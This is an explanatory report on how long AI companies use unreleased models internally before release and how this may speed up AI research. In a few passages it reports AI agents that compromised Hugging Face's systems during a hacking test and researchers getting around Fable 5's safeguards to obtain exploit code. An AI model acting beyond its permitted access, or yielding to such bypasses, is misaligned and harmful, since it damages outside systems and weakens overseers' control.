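# Early internal access to unreleased AI models as a head start on automating AI research

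## What is early internal access, and why might it speed up AI research?

Early internal access is the use of a new AI model by the staff of the company that built it, before outsiders can use it. Leading companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind commonly work with their own models for weeks or months before their customers can, and they keep some models to themselves. Much of an AI company's work is writing code and running experiments on models, and new models are increasingly good at both. A company that has a better model early may therefore build the next one sooner. The size of this speedup is uncertain, and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

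### From training to release

The first stage in building a model is pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network on an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet behave like a useful assistant. Researchers can already study it and experiment on it, though few would use it for programming work.

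The model learns those habits in post-training. Developers train the base model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at particular moments. At some point, one of these checkpoints is good enough for real work. Outsiders rarely learn when this happens because no public event marks it.

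With early internal access, staff can give research work to a new model even while its training continues. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), the announcement of a coding model, reports that the team used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. OpenAI states that work with these early versions improved the later ones. However, the announcement also serves to sell the model, and it doesn't say how much time was saved.

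Internal deployment follows when the company opens the model to its staff for real work, as distinct from testing it. The wait can be very short. With earlier models Anthropic let staff use a checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model for which the company added a day of safety checks before wide internal use. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards.)

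Once a developer has a working checkpoint, it still has to build a product around the model for customers, with an interface, filters against harmful content and connections to other software. It may then release the model to selected partners or approved users (a limited release), and later to any paying customer (a general release). Employees keep using the model throughout. The developer can also keep training a model that its staff already use, so the version they use early on may be weaker than the one customers eventually buy.

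### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the usual definition of internal deployment, which is making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording and adds that a tool engineers have built but do not yet operate is still in development. Using a model to fix the company's training code is therefore internal deployment, but running a safety test on it is not. Companies blur this line in practice, because they learn what a model can do partly by having employees use it in their jobs.

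The word "exclusively" is a bigger problem because, on a strict reading, internal deployment ends the day the first outside partner receives the model, even though nothing has changed for the staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) drops the word for roughly this reason. Its definition covers any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", whether or not customers can also use it. These tasks are work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, such as doing AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems.

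The wider definition better suits a regulator who wants to know which models are involved in a company's training process. Apollo's is more useful for studying head starts because it identifies the period when nobody else has the model. But it misses the advantages that staff keep after release, so the length of that period is only one of the things to measure.

Suppose a company's staff start using model B on 1 March, and customers can buy it from 1 June. The *calendar gap*, the time between internal deployment and general release, is three months. On 1 May, the best model on sale is the older model A, which completes 40 per cent of a set of programming tasks, while model B completes 60 per cent. The *capability gap*, the difference in performance between the best internal model and the best released one, is 20 percentage points on that day. The capability gap closes on 1 June, unless staff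 already have a usable checkpoint of model C. From June everyone uses model B, but a customer hits a usage limit after an hour, while an employee can run a hundred copies overnight on the company's own code. Such differences in budget, limits, tools and restrictions make up the *access gap*.

The three can vary independently. A long calendar gap gives staff little advantage if model B barely improves on model A. A company could also release every model on the day it becomes usable and still give its staff a large advantage over customers by providing them with more computing power.

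### Why research might accelerate

Several authors have made parts of the case that early access speeds up AI research. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. The developer gets the model first. Every model exists inside the company that trained it before it exists anywhere else.
2. The developer needs no customer contract, finished product or licence to use it. Kwon and Casper add that a company controls the environment in which its employees work and knows who they are, so it can accept weaker safeguards than it would for the public.
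3. The most suitable work lies close at hand, in the company's own coding and experiments.
4. That work improves the next model.
5. AI research can therefore begin to accelerate before outsiders see the model that causes the acceleration.

Developers have their models before anyone else and can use them without a contract. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) reports that frontier companies already use AI to accelerate their research, and often use new models for this purpose before the public can. The paper presents findings from a closed-door workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

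The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society. They included Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research, Stephanie Ballard of Microsoft and Kathleen Fisher, a former office director at DARPA, the American defence research agency. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also took part, as did Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the sceptical essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Toner and colleagues treat it as established that companies use models for research before releasing them, and say the disagreement is about what follows from this. But their evidence is private conversation and anecdote, and they give no figures for how many weeks of early use companies get or how much research the companies do in that time.

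In one anecdote, a machine learning researcher said that a model could do well-chosen tasks in 30 minutes that would have taken him hours. In another, an employee of a frontier company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks for training future models), far more than he could have built alone. Both anecdotes concern models more than a year older than the current ones.

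Toner and colleagues also explain why AI companies may get more from AI than other businesses do. Researchers at AI companies know the models' strengths and weaknesses and can choose tasks accordingly. The teams that build the models also know AI research better than any other use, so they tend to develop and test new models with it in mind.

The thousand training environments are one example of how such work feeds into the next model. Models also write training code, produce artificial training data and grade the answers of other models. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because a company's use of its models today affects which products exist later, and when. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Stix and colleagues describe the extreme form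 as a self-reinforcing loop, in which each model helps produce a more capable one that then takes over more of the research.

The weakest link is the step from faster coding to faster progress. Research also involves choosing which ideas to pursue, waiting for experiments to finish and obtaining the chips to run them on. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, shows how much this can matter. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

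1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

Suppose, hypothetically, that coding takes up half of all research time. An old model that makes coding five times faster would speed up research as a whole by a factor of 1.67. A new model that makes coding ten times faster would raise that factor to 1.82. Coding would be twice as fast with the new model as with the old one, but research would be only about 9 per cent faster. Even if coding were instant, the overall factor could not exceed 2.

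Some participants at the CSET workshop expected such bottlenecks to persist. A related view is that automation keeps exposing new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may go quickly but humans stay central to it. Others expected models to take over the slow parts too, with each improvement speeding up the next. Capabilities could also level off even as models automate more and more of the research, because each further advance demands too much computing power or other input. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the matter in advance, since each camp can explain away results that don't fit its view. For example, one observer may see a lasting obstacle where another sees a problem that the next model will remove.

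The disagreement about early access is mainly over how large the head start would be. Early access gives some advantage as long as the new model helps somewhat more than the one it replaces, which can be true even when bottlenecks are severe. Three months with a better model would produce a small, bounded amount of progress if the bottlenecks persist, but might produce a growing lead if improvements compound.

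### A head start over whom?

A head start is the extra research progress, measured in months, that a company makes because it had a model earlier or on better terms. The literature contains more than one baseline for measuring this extra progress.

Much of the strategic writing is about rival developers. Stix and colleagues argue that a company which believes the first to reach human-level AI will take most of the gains has reason to keep its best models off the market, where competitors could use them. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, likewise argues that a company has little reason to sell competitors a tool that could accelerate its own research. These are arguments about incentives, not measurements. A company that withholds a model also gives up revenue that could pay for more chips, although Stix and colleagues suspect that sales may come to look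 small beside what the company could gain by using the model itself. Rivals have unreleased models too, so a company that has had its newest model for three months may still be level with a competitor that has had a similar one for just as long.

Outside researchers in universities, government bodies and independent safety organisations have no such models of their own. Toner and colleagues warn that if research accelerates, the gap between internal and public models may grow, which would make it harder for outsiders to help manage the risks. It could also leave open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further behind the frontier. Outsiders may not notice the change either. Kwon and Casper observe that products leave traces in user reports, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny, whereas outsiders learn about internal use only what the company chooses to disclose.

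Unlike those two comparisons, comparing a company with an imaginary twin bears directly on how soon AI research is automated. The twin has the same people and chips, but its staff must wait for a model's general release before using it in their research. If every leading developer gets its own new models three months early, none gains on the others, but all may move faster than they would if everyone waited. Conversely, a company can increase its lead just by withholding a tool its rivals would have bought, which slows them down without speeding up its own research.

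The twin does not exist, so any estimate of this head start has to be indirect. A model's research speed-up is the wrong measure because it compares research using that model with research using no AI at all, while the twin can use the best models already on sale. The head start comes from the difference between research speed with the unreleased model and research speed with those on sale, for as long as the calendar gap lasts, plus whatever the staff gain from better terms of access.

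## How long were models used inside companies before release, up to 2025?

Up to 2025, companies announced when they released a model, but rarely when staff began working with it. Outsiders who wanted to estimate how long a model was used internally before release had to count from some other event, and the choice of event can change the estimate by months.

### Where the clock starts

The earliest common starting point for measuring internal use is the end of pretraining. The first usable checkpoint comes later, followed by internal deployment and often a public announcement before customers get access. Counting from the end of pretraining tends to overstate how long staff had useful help from the model, because it includes months of post-training. Counting from the announcement usually understates it, because a company needs a working model before it can demonstrate one.

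OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives August 2022 as the month GPT-4 "finished training", about seven months before its release on 14 March 2023. That almost certainly refers to pretraining, because OpenAI kept training the model after August. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the company's alignment team, said OpenAI spent about six months after pretraining making GPT-4 safer and easier to use, according to Fortune (2023).

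The system card describes an early version, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and a launch version with more safety training, but it doesn't date the early one. It says that outside experts hired to probe for dangers had trouble using the base model effectively. If OpenAI's own staff had similar trouble, the useful period began some time after August. Staff would also have started with a weaker model than customers got in March, since OpenAI notes that the final version handled longer inputs and solved problems better than the versions it gave to some early testers.

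Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI used it for support, sales, content moderation and programming, and to help people evaluate the outputs of AI systems (Nicastro, *OpenAI Releases GPT-4*). The last two uses overlap with AI research. OpenAI didn't say when any of this began, so seven months is best read as a rough upper limit on how long it used the model internally before release.

Some outsiders also had the model before March. Microsoft had been using it in the Bing search engine for about five weeks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI debuts GPT-4 after year of training on Azure supercomputer*. OpenAI's *Stripe* (2023) reports that the payments company Stripe had 100 employees devising uses for it earlier that year. OpenAI therefore had exclusive access to GPT-4 for at most six months after pretraining ended.

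OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further refinement before launching GPT-4, partly because it worried that the launch would intensify competition and weaken safety standards across the industry. Forecasters it recruited predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that danger.

### o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3

The longest well-known estimate is for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Buck and Anders write that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog. They count from November 2023, when Reuters reported on a secret OpenAI project called Q\*, to September 2024.

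That starting point is weak. The Reuters story rested on two anonymous sources, who described a letter from OpenAI researchers to the company's board (Hetzner, 2023). Reuters had not seen the letter, and the system could solve grade-school mathematics problems, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A system at that level would have been little help with AI research. The ten months seem to be the time a promising research result took to become a product.

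The starting point could also be put much later. OpenAI reports in its o1 system card that outside testers had access to snapshots of the model, at "different stages of training", from early August 2024. About six weeks later, on 12 September, the company released o1-preview, which OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) calls an early version of o1. The first checkpoint good enough for real work probably appeared between the earlier starting point and this one, but no public source shows when. In the one report of research use, an unnamed person told journalists, while the model was still code-named Strawberry, that OpenAI was using a larger version of it to generate training data for another model. OpenAI did not confirm this.

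The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, is a passing remark. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, Amodei wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". That places the training between about January and April 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison also worked out. Anthropic released two versions under the same name, in June and October 2024, so the gap between training and release was roughly two to five months if Amodei meant the first version, or six to nine if he meant the second.

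The shorter figures are more likely. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, which suggests he means the June version and leaves a gap of two to five months. The remark may also describe training that lasted from January to April, in which case the model was released only about two months after training ended. Willison noticed that the model gave April 2024 as its training cut-off, the date of its most recent training data. If that is accurate, training is very unlikely to have ended before April.

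The calendar gap may be even shorter than two months if Amodei meant only pretraining. In the essay, which argues for controls on chip exports to China, he doesn't specify the stage of training or say whether Anthropic's staff used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for research before June.

The dates for o3, the successor to o1, are much firmer. OpenAI previewed it on 20 December 2024, as Goldman reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'* (2024), and released it on 16 April 2025, just under four months later. Some of the wait was due to product strategy. Voice of Nigeria's *OpenAI to Launch o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Amid Strategy Shift* (2025) reports that OpenAI shelved o3's consumer launch early in 2025, then decided in April to go ahead with it, when GPT-5 was proving hard to put together.

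Some customers had already been using o3 in another form. On 2 February OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, it ran on a version of the "upcoming" o3. Subscribers to the company's Pro plan could therefore use a form of o3 44 days after the preview, though only for the kind of work that deep research did. An OpenAI engineer with direct access to o3 could have tried it on anything. (OpenAI had also released o3-mini in late January, but that was a smaller and cheaper model.)

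The o3 that OpenAI released to customers in April was probably not the version it had shown in December. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that it had been able to "really improve on what we previewed". In December OpenAI claimed a score of over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, but Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, measured about 10 per cent in April, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*. The lower score doesn't show that the released model was worse, because scores can depend heavily on how much computing a model may use on each problem, but the two versions may have been rather different systems. Staff had some form of o3 for at least the four months before its release, though we can only infer how much research they did with it.

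### The olympiad model

On 19 July 2025 Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires written proofs. Three former medallists graded the model's proofs and gave it 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal. In the announcement thread, which Willison reproduced, Wei wrote that OpenAI would release GPT-5 soon but would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months".

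Three models then on sale, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's own o3, missed even the bronze threshold on the same problems (The Decoder, 2025). Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said that the company had done very little work specific to the olympiad and that a public release was possible by the end of the year. He later promised a "much better version" in the coming months and said that public releases now needed a high level of polish (The Decoder, *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*).

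It is hard to say when customers got the same ability, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have named any product as the successor to the olympiad model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that GPT-5.2, released on 11 December 2025, got a perfect score on a qualifying exam for the olympiad. But that exam requires numerical answers rather than the proofs required at the olympiad.

Better evidence came in March 2026, when MathArena, an evaluation platform run by ETH Zurich, gave GPT-5.4 the problems from that year's United States olympiad, a proof contest with the same format. GPT-5.4 scored 95.24 per cent, or 40 points out of 42, according to the training company Enterprise DNA. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) lists the threshold for gold as 25 points. On this evidence, OpenAI's customers had access to equivalent ability within about eight months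 of Wei's announcement, or about five months after it if GPT-5.2 was already good enough.

A determined customer could have matched the result sooner. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a system of prompts that makes a model write a proof, check it for errors and repair it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the system solved as many problems as OpenAI's experimental model. Without it, the three models scored between 21 and 38 per cent, even when the researchers picked the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang designed their prompts after the contest, which may have helped. Still, by October 2025 a good part of the apparent gap came from how people used the models on sale.

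The table lists the dates. The intervals are not directly comparable because they start at different events, none of which is internal deployment.

| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length | Source | Use for AI research before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, 14 March 2023 | About 7 months | OpenAI | Programming and evaluation of AI outputs documented, start date unknown |
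| o1 | Press reports on Q\*, November 2023 | Release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Almost 10 months | Buck and Anders | One unnamed source, unconfirmed |
| o1 | Snapshots for outside testers, early August 2024 | Release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | About 6 weeks | OpenAI | As above |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, January to April 2024 | First release, June 2024 | 2 to 5 months | Amodei | Inferred |
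| o3 | Preview, 20 December 2024 | Deep research, 2 February 2025 | 44 days | OpenAI | Inferred |
| o3 | Preview, 20 December 2024 | Release, 16 April 2025 | Just under 4 months | Goldman for the preview | Inferred |
| Olympiad model | Announcement, 19 July 2025 | Equivalent ability in GPT-5.4, by March 2026 | At most about 8 months | Willison, Enterprise DNA | Inferred, and some observers doubt it |

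### Were the gaps growing?

In the August 2025 AI Frontiers commentary *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Ashwin Acharya, an independent researcher, and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wrote that every model behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spends months inside the company before its release. The commentary, which opens with the olympiad model, adds that systems well ahead of anything on sale "increasingly" stay internal.

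Acharya and Delaney reasoned mostly from the incentive to keep research tools from competitors, which they expected to grow as models improved. They cited an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that GPT-5 had about a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours, and that the length of such tasks was doubling roughly every seven months. They also pointed to a coding assistant that Google had trained on its own data and kept for its own engineers. They concluded that the gap between internal and public capabilities could widen and that companies might never release some important systems. Earlier that year, Stix and colleagues had also predicted that AI companies would use the most advanced future systems internally first.

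This is a reasonable forecast, but there is little evidence that it describes what had happened by 2025, since Acharya and Delaney give no series of dates. Sceptics in online discussions that year thought delays had stayed flat or shortened. GPT-4 was released seven months after its pretraining ended, and the most likely readings of Amodei's remark imply a delay of five months or less for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

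The usual explanation was competition. Buck and Anders argue that OpenAI could wait seven months to release GPT-4 because it was far ahead, and that it probably no longer can. Amodei's essay offers some support for this. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which in Amodei's view essentially replicated o1, only four months after o1-preview came out. A company that held back a model for seven months therefore risked launching something its rivals already had.

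Buck and Anders also expect the pattern to reverse if one company pulls clearly ahead, for example because its models are speeding up its research. It would then feel less pressure to release them. That is close to what Acharya and Delaney predicted, so the two sides disagreed less about incentives than about whether any company was far enough ahead to act on them. (Buck and Anders are also the source of an estimate that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. It concerns what employees know, and it explicitly leaves out the benefit of doing research with newer models.)

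Some sceptics also doubted that staff got much work out of unreleased models. They argued that post-training now added so much of a model's value that an unfinished one was unpleasant to use until shortly before its release. One suspected that OpenAI hardly used the olympiad model for daily work. Another asked why OpenAI's engineers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's public coding tool, if they had models six months ahead of the market. But Anthropic may have been better at coding, so OpenAI's internal models could have been well ahead of its own products and still no better than Anthropic's at writing software.

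The dated cases fit the sceptics' view somewhat better, but they are too few and too mixed to establish a trend. Only the gaps for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are measured from roughly the same stage of development, and those models come from different companies. The sample is also skewed towards long gaps. Outsiders heard about o1 early because of a leak, and about o3 and the olympiad model because OpenAI wanted to show them off. A model that staff used for three weeks before an ordinary launch would have attracted no attention.

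The two sides were also partly measuring different things. The sceptics measured the delay before release in months, whereas Acharya and Delaney cared mainly about how much more capable internal models were than released ones, a gap that can grow even if the delay stays constant. Internal deployment dates would have settled at least the argument about the length of the delay, but outsiders began to get them only in 2026, and only for some models.

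## How long were the gaps in 2026?

The best-documented case of 2026 is Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic disclosed the day its staff could start using the model. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, outsiders still have to infer from other events when internal use began.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available inside the company on 24 February, according to the model's system card. It had first spent 24 hours checking the model's behaviour, because it worried that such a capable model might damage internal systems. On 7 April, 42 days after the internal release, Anthropic made Mythos Preview available outside the company, but only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, through a programme named Project Glasswing. Access was limited because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in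 major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and Anthropic wanted defenders to benefit first.

Ordinary customers got a model of the same class as Mythos Preview on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That was 105 days after Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

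Fable 5 stayed on sale for three days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both new models, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

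Anthropic tested the technique and found that weaker models already on sale could do the same things. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

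The gap was six weeks, three and a half months or four months, depending on the end date chosen. Anthropic's first partners got the model after 42 days, on 7 April, but they could use it only for cybersecurity, not for AI research. The 105 days to Fable 5's release are therefore more relevant for measuring a head start. A stricter observer might ignore the three days in June and count to 1 July, which makes 127 days.

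None of these figures is the calendar gap for a single model. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview, so that model's gap has no end date. Staff almost certainly started using Fable 5, a later model, after 24 February, so its gap was probably shorter than 105 days. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to staff widely on 24 February, but the people training it had presumably been running it for some time before then.

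The suspension may also have reopened the capability gap. Without Fable 5, the best Claude model on sale was presumably Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch post for a rival model, lists Fable 5 at 80 per cent and Mythos Preview at 77.8 per cent. If Anthropic's staff kept Fable 5 while customers could not use it, they had an advantage of about 11 percentage points on this test for 19 days. Anthropic's account of the episode does not make clear whether staff kept access, and the order presumably applied to any foreign nationals among them.

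### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, and at first offered it to only about 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's milder account in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) was that it had told the government about the partners' participation and was starting small at the government's request. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the announcement.

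Unlike the controls on Fable 5, this restriction was formally voluntary. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a framework that would let companies choose to show the government powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release, Fortune (2026) reported. Agencies were still developing the framework when GPT-5.6 was ready. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the quickest route to a general release, but objected to making this process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and people who defend computer systems.

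OpenAI has confirmed an internal testing period in which its researchers used GPT-5.6 far more heavily than they had ever used GPT-5.5. Its launch post gives no dates for that period, but testing had begun before 26 June, because METR (2026) published an evaluation that day crediting OpenAI with monitoring internal deployments and sharing what went wrong in them.

Axios reported that by 26 June OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to government officials for about a month, including in meetings that Sam Altman held at the White House in early June. Some version therefore probably existed by late May, about six weeks before the general release. Late May could be too early an estimate for internal access if officials saw plans and test results for a model that few employees were using yet, or too late if staff had been working with it since the spring.

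### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI disclosed much more about the development of GPT-6 Astra, mostly about its training. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how it uses AI in its own research, describes reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models between 20 July and 6 August. A version of Astra good enough to train further therefore existed by 20 July. But most of the computing power in these experiments went to testing new safety and security measures, and none of this shows that researchers were using Astra for their everyday work.

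OpenAI needed the new measures because some of its agents, during a test of hacking ability, had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

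A second problem arose on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Under the company's risk policy, a model is critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company also planned to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

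Much of this work was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI did not restart a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra met the critical threshold and confirmed that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 45 days after the first of the dated experiments. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the rollout began with a limited set of organisations and that OpenAI promised paying subscribers and developers access "in the coming days". The rollout had begun by 8 September, but The Rundown AI noted that the announcement alone did not establish how far it had got. The general release therefore came some days after 3 September, but the exact date is unclear.

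Staff did use Astra before the announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI then made Astra more widely available to employees as a coding agent. The card's section on internal deployment doesn't give a date for either stage of use. An ordinary OpenAI researcher may have had much less than 45 days of useful access before release, and the August restrictions may have interrupted it. A few people close to the project may have had longer.

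GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have reached customers more directly. OpenAI launched it for paying subscribers and developers at the same time, on 17 November (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026).

Some customers may have used it earlier without knowing. On 2 November several users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the name "gpt-6.2-astra" next to about a fifth of the requests in their usage statistics. 凤凰网's *OpenAI即将发布新模型？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the sightings, says OpenAI had not confirmed them. If the users were right, a working version existed at least 15 days before the launch, and OpenAI no longer had exclusive access to it.

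On launch day, OpenAI also said that many employees used GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper model released alongside Astra, as their default (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026). They had presumably been using it for a while, but we can't tell from this remark how long.

### What held the models back

A company may delay a release because the model is unfinished, it needs more safety testing or security work, or the government wants to look at it first. The company may also lack the chips to serve customers, or prefer a different launch date. These causes affect the head start differently, because some delay only customers' access, while others also delay staff access.

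Staff can get some use out of an unfinished model, as Anthropic's did with the early version of Mythos Preview, so the time a company spends finishing a model tends to extend their head start. OpenAI appears to have worked on GPT-6.2 until shortly before its launch. Early testers complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too soon, and OpenAI believes that some of them tested it without the last-minute improvements, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*.

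Safety testing also delays customers more than staff. Anthropic's alignment review held up its employees for one day. In the month before Fable 5's launch, the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on safeguards against misuse for hacking, which matter less for its own employees.

OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that automated attacks alone took over 700,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. That figure is little help in estimating the delay, because the same work would take a month on 1,000 chips or three days on 10,000.

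Security work is different because it can stop the people who built a model from using it. In August OpenAI restricted what its own researchers could do with Astra, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI also introduced monitoring that added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. A month of such delay gives staff much less than a month of normal use. It is impossible to say how long the security work delayed Astra's release, because OpenAI had not published a planned date. The two-week training pause is a poor guide, because other work may have continued during it and some restrictions lasted longer.

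The effect of government review is easier to measure. Review delayed GPT-5.6 by at most 13 days, and OpenAI used those days for further testing with its partners, so some of the delay might have happened anyway. Customers lost 19 days of access to Fable 5 because of the controls on it. If companies routinely gave the government a model 30 days before release, and staff were already using it by then, the calendar gap could hardly be shorter than a month.

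There is less evidence about chips and commercial timing. OpenAI planned to offer an unusually fast version of GPT-5.6 on Cerebras chips and limited it to selected customers while it expanded capacity, but this did not delay the ordinary version. Companies rarely admit to choosing a launch date for marketing reasons. OpenAI's change of plan over o3 in 2025 shows that product strategy can delay a release by months, and it could have affected any of the 2026 releases without any public evidence.

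Customers in some countries wait longer than others. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11 per cent of these came out later than in the United States or not at all. In the UK, the figure was 7 per cent. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases it found mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or a product that was not ready.

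These delays have probably made little difference to AI researchers in Europe. The UK never had to wait for the world's most capable model at the time. The EU waited once, for 71 days, but only for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, and European developers could build on the model as soon as Americans could. GovAI found no delays to public releases in the first five months of 2026, although companies offered several models only to selected organisations. The June export controls targeted foreigners, but Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone, including American customers.

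### Competition and the year's record

Buck and Anders argued that competition had shortened the gaps since GPT-4. In 2026, less than three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, OpenAI announced a model that was nearly as good at hacking. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models) scored 73.5 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and Mythos Preview scored 74.2 per cent. Anthropic's lead in software engineering lasted longer, at least on SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.6 per cent.

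OpenAI also released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about four months. Frequent releases can narrow the capability gap even if the calendar gap stays the same, because customers already have a fairly recent model.

The table lists the year's cases. "Disclosed" means that the company gave the date itself.

| Model | Earliest internal date | Status of that date | First outside access | General release | Length |
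|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February, staff use | Disclosed | 7 April, selected partners | None | 42 days to limited release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 24 February, staff use of Mythos Preview | Disclosed | 7 April, selected partners | 9 June, suspended from 12 June to 1 July | 105 days, between two models of the same class |
| GPT-5.6 | Late May, previews for the government | Inferred from Axios | 26 June, about 20 companies | 9 July | About 6 weeks |
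| GPT-6 Astra | 20 July, training experiments | Disclosed, but start of staff use unknown | 3 September, selected organisations | Some days after 3 September | 45 days to announcement |
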